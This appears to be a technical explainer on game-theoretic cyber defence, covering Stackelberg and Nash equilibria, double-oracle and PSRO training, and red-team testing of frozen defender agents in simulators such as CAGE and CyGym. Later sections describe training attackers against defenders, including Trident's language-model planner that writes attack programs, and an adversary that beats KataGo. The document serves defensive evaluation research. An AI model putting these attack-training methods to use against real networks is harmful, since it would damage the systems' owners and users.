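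In the two-host example, blue's best commitment is to cover A three times in four. If it covered A less, red would still attack A and succeed more often. If it covered A more, red would move to B, where the loss is greater. Although blue's strategy doesn't depend on what red knows, its payoff does. Blue loses 0.75 on average against an observant red that breaks the tie in blue's favour by attacking A, but 2 against red's Nash mixture.

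### Patrols that cannot skip a target, and attackers who hit several

Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport satisfy the subset condition because each covers a single road. Air marshals don't, because they fly whole tours and can't get off halfway. A sensor that watches an entire subnet and can't ignore one of its hosts would break the condition in the same way. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one patrol that can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together:

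| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's payoff, covered / uncovered | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| Red's payoff, covered / uncovered | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

Red never wants target 3 or 4. If the sides move simultaneously, blue therefore covers the first pair all the time, red attacks target 2, and blue gets −2. If blue can commit, it covers the first pair only half the time. Red then finds targets 1 and 2 equally attractive and attacks target 1, which gives blue 9.5. Blue spends the other half of its time guarding targets that red won't attack, because covering the first pair more often would make red switch from target 1 to target 2.

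To see how common such games are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings, computed a Stackelberg strategy for each game, and checked whether it belonged to any Nash equilibrium. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the share of games where it did not was generally below 6 per cent, and fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew. Air marshals have many possible tours, most of them pairs of flights, so the Stackelberg strategy that IRIS computes probably does belong to a Nash equilibrium.

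The result is much less reassuring when red can attack two or three targets at once. Stackelberg strategies then often failed to be Nash strategies, across a wide range of settings and even when each patrol covered a single target. Here is one of the paper's examples, in which blue can cover one target and red attacks two:

| | Target 1 | Targets 2 and 3 (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's payoff, covered / uncovered | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 |
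| Red's payoff, covered / uncovered | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 |

An attack on target 1 does blue severe damage, and coverage barely reduces it. The only good reason to cover target 1 is deterrence, which works only if red can see the coverage. When blue commits first, it covers target 1 with probability 2/3 and targets 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each. Red then attacks targets 2 and 3, and blue's expected payoff is −5. When the sides move simultaneously, blue's coverage can't influence red's choice, so blue puts all of it on targets 2 and 3, where it prevents more damage. Red always attacks target 1 and either target 2 or target 3, and blue's expected payoff is −12.5.

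The two models do not always differ when red attacks several targets. If the three targets are identical, for example, blue covers them equally in both. If the payoffs are exactly opposed, the minimax theorem still applies however many targets red attacks.

### Relying on a tie

In the two-host example, blue's loss of 0.75 depends on red choosing A when A and B are equally good for it. If red chose B instead, blue would lose 4.5. The usual defence of the tie-breaking rule is that blue can avoid the tie with almost no extra loss. If blue covers A 74 per cent of the time instead of 75, red gains 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, so it strictly prefers A, and blue loses 0.78. This defence goes back to *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), which shows that in generic games, meaning all but exceptional sets of payoffs, the leader's equilibrium payoff is the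 same however the follower breaks ties.

Under the adjusted strategy, a slightly suboptimal attacker could still do much more damage than an optimal one. At 74 per cent, attacking B would lower red's payoff by only 0.04 but raise blue's loss from 0.78 to 4.44. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that this is typical. If both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one blue's best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixture to which red has another best response that is worse for blue. Zero-sum games are an exception, because responses that are equally good for red are equally bad for blue.

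Sometimes blue can't break the tie at all. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give an example with four targets and one patrol, which covers either the first three targets together or the fourth alone:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's payoff, covered / uncovered | 1 / −1 | 100 / 0 | 2 / −2 | 30 / −3 |
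| Red's payoff, covered / uncovered | −1 / 1 | −2 / 2 | −3 / 3 | −8 / 4 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, blue splits its time evenly, which leaves red indifferent between the first three targets. The equilibrium assumes that red then attacks target 2, which would give blue 50. But red never strictly prefers target 2. If blue covers the first three targets slightly less than half the time, red's best choice is target 3, and if blue covers them slightly more than half the time, it is target 1. Either way, blue gets about 0 instead of 50.

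Guo and colleagues therefore judge a strategy by its utility guarantee. This is the best payoff that blue can be sure of, however red breaks ties, by playing that strategy or one arbitrarily close to it. Their replacement, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, is the strategy with the highest guarantee. In the example, blue covers the first three targets 9/14 of the time, and a tiny increase in that coverage makes target 4 red's only best response. Blue gets about 8.8. When no two targets are identical for red, the new equilibrium can be computed by deleting every target that blue can't make red strictly prefer and then finding the strong Stackelberg equilibrium for the remaining ones. This took almost the same time as the original calculation.

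The problem also occurs in random games. In ten sets of 50 such games with 400 to 800 targets, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium overstated the payoff blue could guarantee in 18 to 38 per cent of games. In 4 to 14 per cent, another strategy guaranteed blue more. But if every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, the two equilibria agree as long as the attacked target has some coverage.

Researchers in network defence still often use the optimistic tie-breaking rule. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) treats the strong Stackelberg equilibrium as the standard solution when a defender keeps changing a network's configuration and attackers can patiently observe it. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) adopts the same rule and uses the resulting action to guide a learned defender. A payoff computed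 this way depends on how red breaks ties as well as on what blue does, so it needs checking against a red agent that breaks ties the other way.

### When blue doesn't know whether red is watching

Blue may not know whether red has studied it. In Korzhyk and colleagues' model, red observes blue's mixture with probability *p* and otherwise chooses without seeing it, and blue commits without knowing which will happen. The game is Stackelberg at *p* = 1 and simultaneous at *p* = 0. If a strategy is an equilibrium strategy for blue in both games, it is also one for every *p* in between, because no other commitment would do better whether or not red is watching. Such a strategy exists when red makes one attack and any subset of a schedule is also a schedule, so blue doesn't need to estimate *p* in that case.

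In other games, the equilibrium can require blue to choose at random which mixture to commit to. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) describes a game in which blue has two actions, U and D, and earns 0.5 in the only Nash equilibrium. Blue earns about 9.1 by committing to a mixture that plays either U or D with probability 8/9. Suppose that red observes the mixture 99 per cent of the time. If blue always chose the mixture that favours U, red would expect it and respond accordingly even when it couldn't see it. Blue would then do better by secretly switching to the mixture that favours D, which is just as good when red is watching and better when it isn't. The same argument rules out always favouring D. In equilibrium, blue tosses a coin to choose between the two mixtures, so red has to treat U and D as equally likely when it can't see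 which one blue chose.

Such cases seem to be rare. In tests on random games with 15 actions per side, blue hardly ever had to randomise over mixtures. Its equilibrium strategy often matched a Nash strategy of the original game and quite often a Stackelberg one. But with uniformly random payoffs, the best strategy depended on *p*, so a designer who can't estimate *p* may have to choose between strategies that suit different attackers.

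### Two ways to train, two equilibria

A tester who freezes blue and trains red against it is running the follower's half of a Stackelberg game. Red can play as many episodes as it needs to learn how blue behaves, so it gets about as close to full observation as an attacker can. Red's problem is also simpler than a game. In the model of *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025), for example, red's best response to a fixed defender is the solution to a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning. If the tester repeats this for several frozen defenders and keeps the one with the best score, the tester is also running the leader's half. Training both agents together aims at a Nash equilibrium instead, because each adapts to the other's current behaviour and neither commits to a strategy.

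If red's reward is the exact negative of blue's, both methods have the same goal, the minimax strategy, and a jointly trained defender should do as well in the frozen test as any other. This holds even if red controls many machines, as it can on the factory network in CAGE Challenge 2. But if red has its own reward, such as the value of the data it steals, the theorem that spared blue the choice between the two models covers only a single attack on a single target. An intruder who holds several hosts is closer to the attacker with two attacks. In the two-attack example, the jointly trained defender would leave target 1 uncovered and score −12.5 when frozen, while the best commitment scores about −5. Joint training would also tend to train blue out of the better strategy. With red attacking targets 2 and 3, blue would learn that covering target 1 was a waste, move its coverage away, and lose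 the deterrent.

The agreement in zero-sum games also requires blue to draw a new plan from its mixture for each episode. If blue draws one plan before red's training starts and keeps it, red learns that plan rather than the mixture, and blue is effectively playing a pure strategy.

In *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model*, Wong studied a zero-sum game in which blue first reinforces some nodes of a network, then red sees which ones and attacks others. Wong trained the two sides in alternation with reinforcement learning. In a run on a random 30-node network, blue learned to protect the three nodes whose loss would have cut off everything else, but red still found an attack that disabled a large part of the rest. Whether training settled on an equilibrium depended on the initial parameters and on how Wong defined equilibrium. Wong describes reaching one reliably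 as "still an ongoing issue".

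## Computing equilibria when payoffs come only from a simulator

Wong's alternating training did not reliably reach an equilibrium. The solver for Mumbai's checkpoints did, by keeping every strategy it found and mixing over all of them. Researchers have since applied the same method to agents on simulated networks, where two of its steps are harder. They have no formula for how one policy scores against another, so they estimate the score by averaging many simulator runs. They also can't practically calculate an exact best response, so they train an approximate one.

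### The double-oracle loop

The loop is the double-oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003. An oracle here is a routine that returns a best response, and each side has one. The algorithm starts with a small pool of strategies for each side and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the strategies in its pool. This gives a mixture for blue and a mixture for red.
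2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching all the strategies in the full game.
3. If neither response does better than the current mixture, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the new strategies to the pools, fill in their payoffs, and go back to step 1.

In the two-host game, host A is worth 3, host B is worth 1, and blue can cover one of them. Suppose the pools start with "cover A" and "attack A":

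| Round | Blue's pool | Red's pool | Solution of the small game | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover A | Attack A | Blue loses 0 | Red: attack B, for a gain of 1 |
| 2 | Cover A | Attack A, attack B | Red attacks B and blue loses 1 | Blue: cover B, for a loss of 0 |
| 3 | Cover A, cover B | Attack A, attack B | Blue covers A 3/4 of the time and loses 3/4 | None |

The loop finds the minimax strategy, but in such a small game it has to list every strategy first. It can leave some out if there is a third host, C, worth 1/2. The loop runs the same three rounds as before. Blue's final mixture never covers C, but red would gain only 1/2 by attacking it, less than the 3/4 it already gets. Against red's mixture, blue would lose 1.5 by covering C, more than the 3/4 it already loses. The loop therefore stops without adding C to either pool, and its answer is still an equilibrium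 of the three-host game.

With exact best responses, the loop always ends at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. It stops only when neither side can do better with any other strategy in that game. It must stop eventually, because each round before the last adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many. In the worst case it adds nearly all of them, so it is not guaranteed to take less computation than solving the full game directly.

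In a zero-sum game, the best responses also show how far the loop is from equilibrium. Red's best response gives the worst-case loss of blue's current mixture, which is an upper bound on the value of the game. Blue's best response gives its smallest possible loss against red's current mixture, which is a lower bound. The bounds are 1 and 0 in the first two rounds, and both are 3/4 in the third. If a researcher stops early, blue's exploitability is at most the gap between the bounds.

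### Learned best responses

PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the loop but uses reinforcement learning for the second step. To train blue, the researcher holds red's mixture fixed and draws one red policy from it for each episode, so a standard single-agent algorithm works. The researcher then adds the trained policy to blue's pool and trains red against blue's mixture in the same way. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019), an early application to network defence, combined the double-oracle loop with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

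The proof no longer applies if the learner misses a better response. Suppose breaking into host B takes a long series of exploits, and red's learner never completes the series during training. Neither side finds an improvement in round 1, so the loop stops and returns the result that blue can cover A every time and lose nothing, when its worst-case loss is 1.

If each learned response comes within *ε* of the best response's payoff, the final mixtures are an *ε*-equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain more than *ε* by switching. But the researcher can't measure *ε* without knowing the best response's payoff. Errors early in the loop are less serious, because any policy that improves on the current mixture keeps the loop going. If the learner misses an improvement that exists, however, the loop can stop too early.

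Stronger learners reduce this risk. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, extended the double-oracle loop to take responses from several kinds of learner, so an attack that one learner misses may still enter the pool through another. They also used potential-based reward shaping to speed up training. This gives the agent small extra rewards for progress. For example, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, add

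*β*(*γφ*ₜ − *φ*ₜ₋₁)

to red's reward at each step, where *φ*ₜ is the fraction of hosts that red has compromised, *γ* is the discount on future rewards, and *β* is a small weight. When the discounted rewards are added up over an episode, the middle terms cancel and only the first and last remain. Under standard conditions, the shaping therefore helps the agent learn sooner without changing which policy is best.

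### Simulators with two learners

PSRO needs a simulator in which both sides can learn, and several popular ones do not allow this. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) surveys the main options. Only blue learns in Yawning Titan, and only red learns in the standard version of Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, supports learning on both sides, although CAGE Challenge 2 used scripted attackers. The CAGE 4 scenario adds green agents, which represent ordinary users. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), green agents occasionally let red in by falling for a phishing attack, and blue loses points when green agents cannot do their work.

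Cyberwheel also allows one learning agent on each side. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), blue protects a Cyberwheel network with decoys, and blue's baseline rewards come from human experts.

Lanier and Vorobeychik built the simulator CyGym specifically for game theory. Its devices run workloads that blue values, and its exploits come from the US government's vulnerability database. Red can probe devices or exploit them. Blue can scan, reset or update devices, cut connections between them, and adjust a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. Blue's payoff is the value of the completed work, minus the cost of its own actions and whatever red gains from compromised devices. Red's payoff does not depend on whether the work gets done, so the game is general-sum, and an equilibrium does not limit blue's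 loss against every possible attacker.

### Equilibria on CyGym, from 10 devices to 10,000

Lanier and Vorobeychik first tried the loop on a model of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that US agencies say has been compromising critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The network had 10 devices, and red started with 40 per cent of the active ones compromised. Even at this size there are too many actions to compare, because one action can target any set of devices. Their best-response method, DOAR, therefore scores actions for one device at a time, picks from the top five for each, and merges the choices. They acknowledge that it can miss an attack that helps red only when it hits two devices together.

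Against the trained attacker, the equilibrium defender scored −14.7, compared with −38.4 for doing nothing and −442.2 for a fixed schedule of weekly scans and monthly resets. When red also had a zero-day exploit, unknown to blue, the scores were −32.4, −108.4 and −1,500.1. Lanier and Vorobeychik say these results confirm that the strategies are an approximate equilibrium, but the test is weak because the fixed schedule did far worse than no defence and nobody had trained the alternatives to beat the equilibrium.

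Without the zero-day, the trained attacker earned 1,328 against the equilibrium defender and 1,274 against no defence. This could not happen in a zero-sum equilibrium, because blue could improve its own score by doing nothing. Here, both sides scored higher when blue defended. Blue also scanned less as its work became more valuable, and stopped defending when doing so reduced its payoff enough. Blue was following its payoffs, but an owner who expected the equilibrium to keep intruders out would be disappointed.

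In a follow-up, Lanier and Vorobeychik scaled the method to larger networks with MetaDOAR. Before each action, a small neural network ranks all the devices and passes a shortlist to DOAR. The shortlist grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so it has four devices on a network of 10,000 and five on one of 20,000. MetaDOAR also stores its estimates of how good each action is and reuses them in similar situations.

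Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a bound on the reward lost by choosing only from the shortlist. If the best action on it is never more than *Δ* worse in long-run reward than the best action overall, the total loss is at most *Δ*/(1 − *γ*). With their discount factor *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 100*Δ*, so even small mistakes in the shortlist could matter. The proof assumes that the agent knows the exact long-run value of every action, so it does not cover errors in learning or in the stored estimates.

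The paper reports payoffs on networks of up to 10,000 devices, and MetaDOAR had the highest average at every size. At 1,000 devices it scored 0.140 per device, twice DOAR's 0.070, and at 10,000 it scored 0.010 against 0.006. For 20,000 devices the paper reports only speed and memory use. Both stayed manageable, while standard multi-agent methods ran out of memory. The error bars come from two random seeds.

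The payoff measure is a bigger problem. Lanier and Vorobeychik define the game as zero-sum but report "average player utility", which would always be zero in a zero-sum game. The average can be positive because CyGym's payoffs are general-sum, but a higher average does not show that either player is harder to exploit. The average also levelled off after about three rounds on the 1,000-device network, which could mean that the loop had reached an equilibrium or that the learners had stopped finding improvements.

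### Training against a pool of attackers

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) studies two players fighting over a single resource, with no network. The game extends FlipIt, a model of stealthy attacks in which neither side automatically sees when the other has taken control. At each of 100 steps, a player can do nothing, check who owns the resource, or take it. Checking lowers the player's payoff by 1 and taking lowers it by 2, while the owner gains 1 per step.

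The attackers followed five fixed rules. One struck at regular intervals, for example, and another struck in bursts. Cadet and colleagues trained a defender against a mixture of all five with a method named Flip-PSRO, and compared it with a defender trained on the five in sequence. Some versions of Flip-PSRO gave more weight to attackers that the defender was handling badly. Their results also allow a comparison by worst case:

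| Defender | Average reward | Reward against its worst attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule | 13.8 | −4.9 |
| Trained on one attacker after another | 23.2 | 9.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, equal weights | 25.8 | 9.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, weighted by shortfall against a specialist | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, weighted by failure to hold the resource half the time | 31.1 | 16.4 |

The five specialists, each a defender trained against only one of the attackers, averaged 40.0. Cadet and colleagues highlight the version that averaged 31.1. But if red can choose which of the five attackers to send, the version with the lower average is better, because it never earns less than 22.2.

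Flip-PSRO averaged 32 against attackers that had not appeared in training, and the sequentially trained defender averaged 14. The new attackers were variants of the old ones, such as one that struck every six or eight steps instead of every four, so this is evidence about new timings more than new kinds of attack. Even so, the equal-weights version of Flip-PSRO scored −11.0 against an attacker with longer bursts. The experiments also covered only half of the double-oracle loop, because the defender learned to handle a fixed list of attackers and Red never trained.

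### Choosing which match-ups to simulate

In the full loop, both pools grow, and every policy in one pool must play every policy in the other. Lanier and colleagues argue that these match-ups take up most of the computing time. Solving the small game takes milliseconds, and training a best response is one run of limited length. But two pools of 14 policies have 196 match-ups, which take 784 episodes at four episodes each. Adding a policy to each of two pools of size *k* creates 2*k* + 1 new match-ups, so each round needs more new episodes than the last.

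Many of these payoffs make no difference to the answer. In the three-host game, neither side uses C in equilibrium, so nobody needs to know what happens when blue covers C and red attacks it. To check that blue has no better strategy, a researcher needs the payoff of each blue strategy against the ones red actually plays, and the same holds for red. If the pools have *n* blue and *m* red strategies, and the equilibrium uses *s* and *r* of them, the number of payoffs needed is

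*nr* + *ms* − *sr*

With 21 strategies per side, this is 80 of the 441 match-ups if each side mixes over two strategies and 360 if each mixes over twelve.

A researcher does not know in advance which strategies the equilibrium will use, so Lanier and colleagues' method, regret-weighted payoff sampling, estimates them as it runs. It first trains three small neural networks on different random samples of the payoffs measured so far, including those from earlier rounds. The networks predict the missing payoffs, and the method measures uncertainty about each match-up by how much their predictions differ.

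The method then solves 32 variations of the game. Each variation leaves out a fifth of the strategies and replaces the missing payoffs with random draws around the predictions. Averaging the solutions gives a weight *p*ᵢ for each blue strategy and *q*ⱼ for each red one. Each unmeasured match-up gets the score

*p*ᵢ × *q*ⱼ × (disagreement between the networks)

and the method simulates those with the highest scores. For example, a match-up with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and a disagreement of 0.1 scores 0.02. A match-up with weights of 0.05 each and a disagreement of 0.5 scores about 0.001, so it has to wait even though the networks know much less about it.

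The weights could be wrong, so the method blends each side's weights with an even spread over all its strategies. This keeps a strategy in consideration even if none of the 32 solutions used it. The method also picks a match-up at random 15 per cent of the time. Lanier and colleagues prove that some random choice is necessary. The networks receive only a short description of each policy, and two policies can have the same description but very different payoffs. A deterministic rule that relies on these descriptions and past results can therefore miss the one attack that matters.

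The main experiment used two artificial games with 21 strategies per side. In the first, each strategy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three fields that the players value differently. The pools grew from three strategies to 14 over twelve rounds, and each method could simulate 5 per cent of the match-ups per round. Exploitability here is the most that either side could gain by switching to any of the 21 strategies, as a fraction of the payoff range. These are averages over 16 runs:

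| Method | Episodes spent on payoffs | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Random match-ups, no predictions | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every match-up | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The new method clearly beat minimum-regret-first search, the best alternative with the same budget, which concentrates on the pairs of strategies that look closest to stable. On the hidden-quality game, it also had a lower average than full simulation while using a third as much simulation, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.057). Full simulation was better on Colonel Blotto, where each side mixes over about twelve strategies, so most of the payoff table matters and less of it can be skipped.

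Prediction contributed more than the choice of match-ups. When Lanier and colleagues kept the predictions but chose match-ups at random, exploitability on the hidden-quality game fell from 0.113 to 0.058. Choosing match-ups with the scoring rule lowered it further, to 0.024. This game is unusually easy to predict because the networks' descriptions of the strategies include the hidden qualities. In a smaller comparison of five runs, replacing those descriptions with random numbers raised the method's exploitability from 0.045 to 0.060, slightly worse than the 0.053 for minimum-regret-first search.

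The tests on network simulators were much smaller. On CyGym, each side had six policies, and every method started with 25 of the 36 payoffs. Regret-weighted sampling reached the lowest exploitability after simulating one more match-up, while minimum-regret-first search needed most of the remaining eleven. But choosing match-ups at random, with the same predictions, did almost as well. Regret-weighted sampling also did best at the smallest simulation budgets on a new game with prompt-injected agents. On Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated additional match-ups did about equally well, because the differences between policies were smaller than the noise in their scores.

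The drop from 0.091 to 0.024 comes from an artificial game, and there is no comparable result yet for a network with growing policy pools. Lanier and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of payoff errors, but only for policies already in the pools. They trained no new attackers in the network tests, so low exploitability there means only that no red policy already in the pool did much better than red's mixture.

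### What "equilibrium" means here

Training a new attacker is a harder test, but the result depends on the learner. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a conference poster by one of Palmer's co-authors, gives figures for the method with several kinds of learner. Miles defines exploitability as the amount red gains by switching from its current strategy to a newly trained best response. It fell from 39.52 to −12.50 on CAGE Challenge 2 and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 on another simulator, PrimAITE.

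True exploitability cannot be negative, because red can always keep its current strategy and gain zero. A result of −12.50 means the new attacker did worse than the ones red already had. Miles treats this as the desired outcome, with red "unable to win". The fall from 39.52 is some evidence for this reading, since training produced a much better attack against the original defender. But the final figure could reflect a strong defence, a failed training run, or both.

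The equilibrium also depends on the simulator's settings. When Cadet and colleagues made the penalty for checking the resource much smaller, their best fixed rule became checking at every step and retaking the resource as soon as it was lost. On CyGym, raising the penalty for defending was enough to make blue stop defending. A designer who sets such a penalty wrongly will compute an equilibrium for a game that doesn't match the owner's network.

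An equilibrium reported from policy-space response oracles (PSRO) shows only that neither learner found a profitable deviation in that simulator with the training it had. Apart from sampling error, blue's loss to the strongest attacker found is a lower limit on its worst-case loss. The minimax theorem guarantees an upper limit, but results against a learned attacker cannot establish one.

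## Testing a frozen defender by training an attacker against it

Researchers usually train and test blue agents against scripted attackers. When red is fixed, blue faces a single-player problem, and the solution is a best response to that script. Game theory predicts that such a defender can do very well against the script and still do badly against the attacker that is worst for it. To look for that attacker, a tester can freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it.

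In the two-host game, suppose the script always attacks host B, which is worth 1. Blue learns to cover B every time and gets a perfect score. But always covering B is the most exploitable strategy in the game, and an attacker trained against it would switch to host A and gain 3.

A more varied script may not help. If the script attacks each host with probability 1/2, blue loses 0.5 on average by covering A and 1.5 by covering B, so it learns to cover A every time. Training against red's equilibrium mixture would not teach blue its minimax strategy either, because blue loses 3/4 on average whatever it does.

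### Specialists in two scripts

CAGE Challenge 2 encouraged this kind of specialisation because entrants knew which scripts their agents would face. As Kiely and colleagues describe, the hierarchical entries used a selector to identify the current script and hand control to the policy trained against it. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tested the winning entry, CardiffUni, against a slower version of the Meander script. The selector wrongly chose the policy trained against B-line, another script, and the defender did very badly.

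The ensemble that came second had similar problems. In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), its designers Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues tested it and five other trained defenders on altered networks. When they swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, the ensemble's total loss tripled, from 57 to 172 points. Adding routes from the user machines to the servers, a more likely mistake in a real simulator, raised the loss by only about a quarter.

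They also altered the attacker. Meander never goes back to a host it has exploited, even if blue has since removed it from that host. The new version, RandomMeander, can go back, but it also wastes turns on hosts it already controls. Three simple baseline defenders, including one that did nothing, lost less to RandomMeander than to Meander, but five of the six trained defenders lost more, by 11 to 65 per cent. The ensemble lost only about 7 points more, but nobody had trained RandomMeander to beat it.

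In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers against finished defenders, including CardiffUni. On the original network, with no new abilities, their best attacker carried out an Impact on the operational server in 66 per cent of time steps, while the scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, never did. At 10 points per Impact, blue would lose about 660 points over 100 steps, compared with about 14 against B-line and 17 against Meander in the competition.

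The same method did much less damage to KEEP, a defender that represents the network as a graph. On the original network, the trained attacker never achieved an Impact against KEEP, although KEEP lost 42 points to it, compared with 15 to the scripted attacker B-line and 17 to the scripted attacker Meander. Training against scripts can therefore produce a fairly robust defender but does not guarantee one, and the scores against the scripts did not show which of the two defenders was fragile.

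Trained defenders are not always best responses either. King and colleagues found that a defender trained only against Meander scored slightly lower against Meander than one trained against both scripted attackers. A best response to Meander would have scored at least as high, so training against Meander alone must have missed a better policy.

The best-known example of a trained attacker beating a strong frozen opponent comes from the board game Go. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could still beat it, because it was a best response to KataGo's mistakes and otherwise played Go poorly.

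### How Trident trains its attacker

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on CAGE Challenge 4. Its attacker uses three language models in sequence. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack, a planner proposes a strategy, and a coder turns the strategy into a program that controls red for a whole 500-step episode. If the program crashes, the coder can try to repair it up to three times.

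Only the planner learns. It is a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate copy against each frozen defender. Asking a language model to choose all 500 actions would have been too slow, so the planner produces one program per episode. It therefore makes a single decision and gets a single reward, which makes this a contextual bandit problem.

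For each log summary, the planner proposes eight strategies, and the system runs all of them against the defender. If strategy *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

Training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This method, group relative policy optimisation, compares strategies with each other, so it doesn't need a separate network to estimate how good each situation is.

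In CAGE 4, the program changes three parts of the standard scripted attacker: the probability of choosing each action, the priority of each host, and the handling of new observations. Changing the script makes the code less likely to fail than choosing red's actions from scratch, but it also rules out any attack that the script's framework can't express.

The four CAGE 4 defenders were a retrained KEEP, two versions of H-MARL (a hierarchical team of agents), and MARL, a simpler team whose members each learn from their own local observations. Masukawa and colleagues compared Trident with the standard script, with the same planner before training, with GPT-4o as the planner, and with an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker that chooses one action at a time. These are blue's average scores, where lower means more damage:

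| Attacker | KEEP | HMARL3 | HMARL4 | MARL | Average worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | 36% |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 49% |
| Untrained 7B planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 183% |
| Trident | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 628% |

On Cyberwheel, where blue can earn points by luring red to decoys, Trident reduced the defender's score from 4,575 to 36.

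Training the planner clearly helped. The untrained planner already did considerable damage, though its average, unlike Trident's, leaves out programs that failed to run. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because GPT-4o is a 2024 model far behind today's best, and because Masukawa and colleagues had developed their prompts around the 7-billion-parameter model.

### What the 628 per cent measures

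The headline figure is an average of four percentages, so it depends heavily on how well each defender did against the script. HMARL4 lost more points to Trident than any other defender, but it adds the least to the average because it also lost 941 points to the script. The four defenders' combined losses rise from 1,447 points against the script to 6,892 against Trident, an increase of 376 per cent.

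A rise in loss also differs from exploitability. In the two-host game, a defender that always covers A loses nothing to a script that always attacks A. A trained attacker would switch to B and raise the loss to 1. But even an optimal defender would lose an average of 3/4 to an optimal attacker, so only 1/4 of that rise is exploitability.

Trident's scores are also only lower limits on each defender's worst-case loss. Apart from sampling error, KEEP's worst-case loss is at least 2,084 points, and red gains at least 1,881 by switching from the script to Trident's attack. Nobody has calculated the value of the game for CAGE 4, so it isn't clear how much of that loss a better defender could avoid. HMARL3 lost only 850 to the attacker trained against it, which suggests that KEEP's loss is well above the game's value, but a stronger attacker might do just as much damage to HMARL3.

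Some of the damage may come from weaknesses that can be found without training an attacker. Rice and colleagues adjusted the script's settings by hand, and their attacker lowered the score of HMARL3's released version to −843, almost the same as Trident's −850.

The table also shows that a trained attacker can miss much of the damage a defender is open to. The ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker trained for 4 million simulator steps per defender, more than three times as many as Trident. Yet it did a third as much damage to HMARL4 as the untrained script did, and was at least 1,927 points short of a best response against that defender. If it had been the only attacker in the study, HMARL4 would have looked about as robust as KEEP, with a loss of just over 300 points. On Cyberwheel, though, the same method did slightly better than Trident and lowered the defender's score to −66.

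Trident's own figures also understate the worst case. In one experiment, Masukawa and colleagues gave the coder only one attempt at each program, and three training runs against HMARL3 ended at −646, −741 and −1,358. They treat the last result as an outlier that shows unstable training, which is reasonable if the aim is a reliable training method. For a tester, it is the most useful of the three because it raises the lower bound on HMARL3's worst-case loss from 850 to 1,358.

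A tester should therefore train several kinds of attacker, repeat each run, and keep the most damaging result instead of the average. The tester should then score that attacker again on new episodes, since the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. The comparison should also include the script, because if a trained attacker does worse than the script, its training failed.

### What red gets points for

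Trident's attacker trains on milestones instead of blue's loss, so it is not the opponent in the zero-sum game. In CAGE 4 it earns 0.3 points for gaining root access to a host and 0.2 for an Impact, with smaller rewards for earlier steps, a bonus for speed, and deductions for failed or invalid actions. Blue loses points when red completes an Impact or when ordinary users can't do their work, but not when red merely gains root access.

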